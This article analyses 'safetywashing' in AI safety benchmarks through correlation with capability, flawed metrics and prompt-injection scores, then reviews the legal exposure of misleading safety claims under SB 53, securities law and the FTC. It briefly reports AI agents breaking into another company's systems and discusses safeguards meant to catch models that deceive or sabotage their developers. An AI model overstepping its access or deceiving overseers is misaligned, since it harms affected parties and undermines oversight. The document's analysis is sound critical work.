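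2. Rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread marks doesn't dominate the rest.
3. Find the table's first principal component. This is the set of weights, one for each test, that spreads the models out as far as possible when each model's rescaled marks are multiplied by the weights and added up. (The squares of the weights must sum to 1, or larger weights would always win.)
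4. Treat that weighted sum as the model's capabilities score.
5. Run the same models on the safety benchmark, arrange the marks so that higher means safer, and calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

A single number can summarize a model's scores on twelve tests because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Among the chat models, the first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores.

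### A worked example

Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the models. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − (6 × sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's capability rank and its safety rank. The result ranges from 1, when the two rankings are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. This invented example ranks five models on capability and on two safety benchmarks, and a rank of 5 means the most capable or the safest model.

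| Model | Capability rank | Rank on benchmark X | d² for X | Rank on benchmark Y | d² for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 22 |

- For X, ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9.
- For Y, ρ = 1 − (6 × 22) ÷ (5 × 24) = 1 − 132 ÷ 120 = −0.1.

Suppose the developer of Model E announces that E's first place on X proves how much the developer has invested in safety. The score doesn't support that, because anyone who knew the capability ranking could have predicted the result. The developer may still have worked hard on safety, and E may be the safest of the five to use. Model C's developer has a slightly better argument, since C outscored a more capable model.

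Model B scored highest on benchmark Y although it is the second least capable model. Its developer can say that the score isn't a by-product of capability, but can't yet say that it measures safety, because random scores would also tend to have a near-zero correlation with capability.

Five models are far too few for a real test, because random safety ranks would give a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, 45% of the time. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Safety, or Just Capability?* when they compared two safety tests for AI agents. The correlation across seven models was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but it was 0.02 across 18 models.

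### What Ren and colleagues found in 2024

Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%, and count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, two of their capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate at 81.5%.

| Test | What earns a good mark | Capabilities correlation |
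|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Brier score | Being right, with suitable confidence | 95.5% |
| RMS calibration error | Suitable confidence alone | 20.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotypes | 28.5% |
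| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Weapons knowledge | Lacking dangerous biological, chemical and hacking knowledge | −81.1% to −87.5% |

(The two calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, instead of the combined capabilities score.)

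Around half of the benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. The models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the most capable ones it lists, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, are now far behind the frontier.

The two rows on calibration show how much a result can depend on the formula. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, for which lower is better, adds a penalty for poor calibration to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is always 90% sure and is right 90% of the time has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while one that is always 60% sure and is right 60% of the time has a score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the whole difference comes from the second term. The RMS (root mean square) calibration error leaves out that term and is zero for both models.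 A developer could truthfully report a better Brier score as progress in "honesty about uncertainty" when its model had only learned more facts.

On the tests with negative figures, more capable models tended to do worse, so a company can't expect to improve its scores by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues conclude that the weapons-knowledge tests are not prone to safetywashing. That is right for frontier developers, but the maker of a weak model could still advertise its lack of knowledge as a safety feature. A model can also score low because it refuses to answer. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 of these questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and marked its 666 refusals as wrong answers. A model that could explain how to make a toxin but refuses poses a risk that a model without the knowledge doesn't, because an attacker may find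 a way past the refusal.

### Bias tests can pass where oversight tests fail

Critics who complain that an announcement ignores catastrophe are concerned with which harm the speaker addressed. The capabilities correlation instead tests whether a score reflects anything beyond general ability. CrowS-Pairs passes this test, with a correlation of 28.5%, although it has nothing to do with human extinction. A company that reports an improvement on it may be making real progress on a harm that some critics consider too small.

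GPQA's creators hoped that its very difficult questions would support experiments in "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. This research is closely tied to worries about losing control of AI. But a model's GPQA score mostly tracks its capability, so a company that cited the score as progress on oversight would be claiming safety credit for a more capable model.

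Ren and colleagues go further and describe much research on scalable oversight as repackaged capabilities work, but their figures don't establish that. The correlation concerns only the model's own accuracy, which need not be the measure of success in an oversight experiment. The more interesting result is whether a person who can't answer a question alone gets the correct answer from a model that can.

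Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind presented results on the disambiguated part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety measure for its Gemma models. In that part, the passage contains the answer, so a model mainly has to read it properly. In the ambiguous part, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and a model should say so instead of relying on a stereotype. The test's creators included the disambiguated part as a contrast to the ambiguous one, and its capabilities correlation is 76.8%. Ren and colleagues call this kind of misuse "safetywashing", though they describe Google's choice as a mistake and quote no reply from the company. A reader who took the score as evidence of less prejudice would have been misled whether or not Google intended it.

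### What the correlation can't settle

The correlation is calculated across different models at one time, so it can't show what happens when a developer changes a single model. The Brier score, for example, is a reasonable way to compare two calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy may barely change. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general gains in capability would predict. A developer that can show such a before-and-after result has good evidence for its claim, even if the benchmark correlates strongly with capability across the industry.

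Capability and safety scores might also rise together because the companies with the most computing power can afford the largest safety teams, even if neither score affects the other. Ren and colleagues have partial evidence against this explanation. They also tested base models, which have not yet been trained to be helpful and cautious assistants. In those models, TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 69.7% with capability, and MT-Bench 64.2%. If the link is nearly as strong before safety training begins, that training can't account for most of it.

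Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences between scores. A test on which every model scores between 96% and 97% could have a correlation of 1 with capability, but such small differences would be of little use in advertising. Ren and colleagues recognise this when they say that a benchmark is most useful for safetywashing if scores also rise steeply with capability.

Finally, greater capability can itself reduce some harms. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems should cause fewer accidents, but point out that malicious users can do more harm with them. They want developers to claim improved safety only when safety has improved relative to capability. That rule is sensible for deciding which research to fund but too strict as a test of honesty. "Our new model makes fewer medical errors" can be true and useful. The statement becomes misleading if the company adds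 that its safety research produced the improvement, or that the model is therefore safer in general.

### Later studies

Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that ranked models reliably, to see whether tests meant to measure the same thing put models in the same order. Capability tests usually did, but tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content often didn't. A developer choosing among several bias tests might therefore find that its model ranks near the top on one and near the bottom on another.

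Their results support Ren and colleagues only modestly. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts, but the average difference was just 0.04. It was 0.06 among models released from October 2024 onwards, so the pattern isn't confined to old models.

Desai and colleagues also found that how a test is marked can matter more than its subject. Tests judged by another AI model tended to rank models alike, whatever they were supposed to measure. A low capabilities correlation therefore doesn't prove that a test measures something distinct. Jailbreak tests often use an AI judge, while many capability tests are multiple-choice, so part of the gap between them could come from the marking. Marking can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench uses an AI judge and still had a capabilities correlation of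 78.7%.

The study is least reassuring about BBQ. Accuracy on that test had a stronger correlation with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, by 0.15 on average. In one example, the passage says only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. (The result seems to conflict with the −37.3% that Ren and colleagues found for BBQ's ambiguous questions. The studies used different models and may have scored the test differently, since BBQ provides a measure of bias as well as one of accuracy.)

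Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A June 2026 system card from Anthropic lists BBQ in a chapter called "Safeguards and harmlessness". Desai and colleagues don't accuse either company of safety-washing, but they say relying on this one measure leaves a significant gap.

High marks on BBQ are also common. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives results for six leading models on a set of safety tests from Stanford University. Their BBQ accuracy ranged only from 0.93 to 0.99, while their scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, ranged from 0.40 to 0.98. A developer may truthfully advertise 97% on BBQ, but its rivals can claim nearly the same, and readers learn little from the score about how the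 developer's model handles bias.

Wang, Han and colleagues found that the same benchmark can pass or fail depending on the scoring metric. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which were unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, while the share of safe records that models recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16.

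R-Judge's official score has a fault that no capabilities correlation would reveal. The score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction p of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets:

F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69 without reading any of them. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A company could therefore outscore those five with a model that flags everything.

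*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and calls for a clearer connection between what a test measures and the risk it is meant to represent. A low correlation between a benchmark's scores and models' general capabilities doesn't establish that connection.

### Three prompt-injection scores from OpenAI

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI system will read, such as a web page, hoping the system will obey it. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, compares the scores OpenAI reported for three of its models on a test of resistance to such attacks. The calculation is short if the models' release order also reflects their capability.

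| Model | Score | Failures | Capability rank | Safety rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 2.9% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.3% | 3.7% | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The sum of d² is 6, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (3 × 8) = −0.5. Three models from one company can't establish a correlation, since even a ρ of 1 would occur by chance one time in six. The figures do show that newer models didn't always score higher on this test. The size of the differences matters as well as the ranking, because failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

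Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI didn't describe exactly what it was measuring, and he thinks 99.8% is too high for a realistic test, though he doesn't call the scores safety-washing. If he is right, the score would have been a poor basis for advertising GPT-5.4 as secure, whether or not it correlates with capability. OpenAI can answer that it published the lower figure for its newer model, which a company trying to hide bad news would have left out.

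Anthropic has published unflattering results too. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, it reported that the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 also answered more of the factual questions than Mythos 5 did, getting more right and more wrong, and its net score was slightly lower. This kind of net score has the same weakness as the Brier score, because it combines what a model knows with its willingness to admit ignorance. If the score is right answers minus wrong ones, a model with 60 right and 10 wrong ties with one that has 70 right and 20 wrong, though the second gives twice as many false answers.

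A developer could test a particular safeguard more directly by running the same model with the safeguard on and off. The model's underlying knowledge and reasoning would be the same in both runs, so general capability would be unlikely to explain a difference in the failure rate. The developer should also report how many harmless requests the model refused in each run, since a safeguard that blocks every request would also lower the failure rate.

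## When a misleading safety claim breaks the law

A developer that invents a benchmark score has probably broken the law, while one that boasts about a genuine but meaningless score may not have. Critics can accuse either of them of safety-washing without going to court. To turn the criticism into a legal claim, somebody needs:

- a statement specific enough to be true or false;
- evidence that it is false, or that it is likely to mislead its audience;
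- a reason to think it is material, meaning that it could affect a decision such as whether to buy a product or a share;
- the power to act on it, which usually belongs to a regulator, a state's attorney general or an investor who lost money.

US courts generally treat statements like "We take safety seriously" as "puffery", praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. No record could contradict such a statement. Adept's "safest path to general intelligence" would probably count as puffery too. A company takes a much greater legal risk by saying "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before release", because its logs and emails will show whether it did. Even if the claim is true, it can mislead, for instance if the company tested an earlier, weaker version of the model.

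When a federal agency demanded documents from OpenAI in October 2026, the company replied that safety remained a priority, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Nobody could sue over that reply, because the law treats such vague praise as puffery. The rule is based on the assumption that people discount vague praise, but Vaintrob and other critics worry that a general impression of responsibility is what misleads people. The law therefore doesn't cover much of what they criticize.

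### Consumers and investors

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in US commerce. In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC said it treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The FTC has long brought cases against companies that broke their own published privacy policies, and it could use the same reasoning against one that broke a safety promise.

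It would be hard to show that promises about catastrophe are material, meaning likely to affect customers' choices. Parents may well choose a chatbot because its maker says it is safe for teenagers, but few customers choose one because of what the developer says about losing control of future models.

States have similar laws. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). The allegations concern product safety.

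Securities law protects investors from false statements of material fact and from half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* that investors can't sue over pure silence under the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers these statements. A company that tells investors about its parental controls without mentioning the risk of human extinction has therefore probably not misled them, but it has misled them if it says it tested for every serious danger it knows of when it skipped biological weapons.

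The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has already punished "AI washing", which means exaggerating a product's use of AI. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers. Delphia had told clients that it used AI to analyse their personal data and choose investments, but the SEC found that it had never built that ability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but humans were helping with the vast majority of orders. Presto paid no penalty. None of the three companies admitted or denied the findings.

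These cases concerned claims about the technology's capabilities rather than its safety. The same reasoning would apply to a company that told investors about safety tests it had never run. But Delphia was an easy case for the SEC because the advertised system didn't exist. Developers accused of safety-washing have usually run some tests and installed some safeguards, so the dispute is over whether they did enough to justify the claim.

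Securities law may soon matter more to frontier developers. Infobae reports that Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. A company that does so is liable for materially false statements in its registration document, even if it made them innocently. Safety claims in that document therefore carry more legal risk than the same claims in a blog post.

### California's ban

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, prohibits two kinds of materially false or misleading statements (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). No frontier developer may make such a statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make one about whether it has carried out or complied with its own safety framework. A frontier developer is one that has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations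 to train a model. It counts as large if it also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The prohibitions don't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but careless claim therefore isn't protected. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists this exception among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Those changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Without those audits, the state will find it harder to discover false statements.

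Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The section sets a penalty only for large developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers smaller ones too. Gallagher doubts that the sum will deter anyone, since investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion. A public finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk might cost it more than the fine.

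| Law | Safety claims it reaches most easily | Who enforces it | Safety claims it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Claims to customers, such as "safe for teenagers" or "we don't keep your data" | The FTC; state attorneys general under state laws | Claims that don't affect what consumers choose, including most about extinction |
| Securities law | Claims to investors about tests, safeguards or incidents | The SEC; investors in some cases | Vague assurances; claims too minor to affect an investment |
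| SB 53 | Claims about catastrophic risk and compliance with a safety framework | California's Attorney General | Claims about bias, privacy and everyday product harms |

All three laws are aimed at companies. When Peter Kyle told the public that the British institute's work wouldn't change, any remedy lay with Parliament and the press. SB 53's ban also concerns what developers say, so an announcement about chatbots and homework doesn't violate it by leaving out bioweapons. (A large developer must still publish a framework on catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model.)

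### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

An early dispute over SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher writes for, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that this rating required. These are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work. The group was accusing OpenAI of breaking a promise, and Gallagher's account doesn't use the term "safety-washing".

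The dispute depends on three passages in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety framework that Coggins and colleagues criticised for guaranteeing nothing.

| Part of the framework | What it provides | Does it mention long-range autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of High cyber capability | A model that could bypass OpenAI's technical controls might undermine its handling of all other risks | Yes, the danger arises "in conjunction with" it |
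| Safeguards for High cyber capability | Safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment | No |
| Response to long-range autonomy | A "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Only as the title of the row |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) concedes that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any High cyber model needed the safeguards before large-scale internal use. The company said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction. It said it would clarify this in future versions. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

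Critics considered the criteria clear. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53. He thought OpenAI was calling the criteria unclear instead of admitting it hadn't followed its plan. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI safety writer Steven Adler also found the wording clear. The Midas Project argued that any ambiguity was OpenAI's to fix, and that the company should have done so before the release.

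OpenAI's best argument is that the framework calls the safeguards "risk-specific". If the risk requires both hacking ability and autonomy, the safeguards might be required only for models that have both. The column that mentions the safeguards report is also headed "Potential response", which doesn't sound mandatory. The strictest reading of that row would have required a report for earlier models that OpenAI had rated High for biology, and OpenAI may never have intended that.

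The critics still have the better reading, because the line that requires the safeguards contains no condition about autonomy, and OpenAI could easily have added one when it wrote the rules for itself. OpenAI's own reading also causes it trouble, since it admits in the system card that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. According to the same card, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. That falls short of long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, but it makes it harder to justify confidently denying that the model has this capability.

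The disputed line concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, although the allegation is often summarised as a release without required safeguards. The company had some protection there because it had been monitoring how its staff used its models for the previous five months, but it reviewed the records afterwards, so it couldn't stop harm as it happened. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

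#### Two possible violations

The good-faith exception affects only one of the two claims California could bring. It doesn't affect a claim that OpenAI failed to follow its published framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks and makes no exception for an honest misreading. If a court adopted the critics' interpretation, OpenAI could be liable even if it sincerely believed its own interpretation.

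The other possible claim is that OpenAI misled people about its compliance. The system card's introduction says that treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards". A reader who stopped there would think OpenAI had activated all of them. But the company disclosed its narrower interpretation and the weakness of its monitoring later in the same document, which is strong evidence of good faith. The state would probably have to argue that the interpretation was unreasonable. On the published evidence, the claim that OpenAI failed to comply is stronger than the claim that it misled people.

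OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53, and that its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgment about autonomy. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

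### The FTC investigation

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes the investigation as covering alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

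The investigation also covers METR, which Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyse safety incidents involving their AI agents. On 14 October the FTC sent both companies demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. An agency would need such records to compare what a company told customers with what it knew, but requesting them doesn't show that the FTC has found a mismatch.

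On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other companies received similar demands, but the agency didn't name them. In share-offering papers filed that day, Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that the companies' records showed their systems were following instructions during the incidents, not acting by themselves. If he is right, a company that blames a "rogue" model could be misleading the public about who was responsible. Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which has since ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately.

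The FTC has not said whether it found any violation, as Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. As of 4 November, when the latest detailed report on the investigation's progress appeared, the agency had announced no action against either company and no dates for the testimony. As of December 2026, the investigation therefore shows only that federal officials are looking into possible deception, not that either company engaged in safety-washing.

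### Does liability make companies vaguer?

If a company can be sued for saying "we tested for X" but not for saying "we take safety seriously", its lawyers will prefer the second sentence. Some people worried that SB 53 would discourage developers from discussing catastrophic risk at all. A shift to vague language would replace one kind of washing with another, since Elsayed counts vague terminology as a form of AI washing and compares it to labelling food "natural" without any criteria.

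The best evidence that liability makes companies cautious is the thin framework Anthropic published just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher reports that it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She adds that it is so easy to follow that an auditor would probably find Anthropic had complied. The timing fits the theory, but this is one company, as described by a critic, and Anthropic may have had other reasons to keep a legal filing short.

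In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, published while SB 53 was in force, OpenAI stated plainly that its monitoring fell short and that it lacked a robust test for autonomy. A ban on misleading statements can encourage such admissions, because a company that discloses a weakness is harder to accuse of hiding it.

SB 53 also limits how much a large developer can leave undisclosed. The developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, from danger thresholds to the use of outside assessors, and summarise its risk assessment results for each new frontier model. But the legislature set no standard for how precise a framework must be, and a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically asks companies to choose their own plan, be honest about it and not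 violate it.

Two examples can't show whether liability makes developers' safety claims vaguer, and there doesn't seem to be a systematic study of the question. Researchers could count the checkable claims in developers' safety documents before and after 1 January 2026, and compare large developers with those below the $500 million threshold. Liability would be a likely cause if only the large developers became vaguer, but if both groups did, competition or a change of fashion would explain it at least as well.
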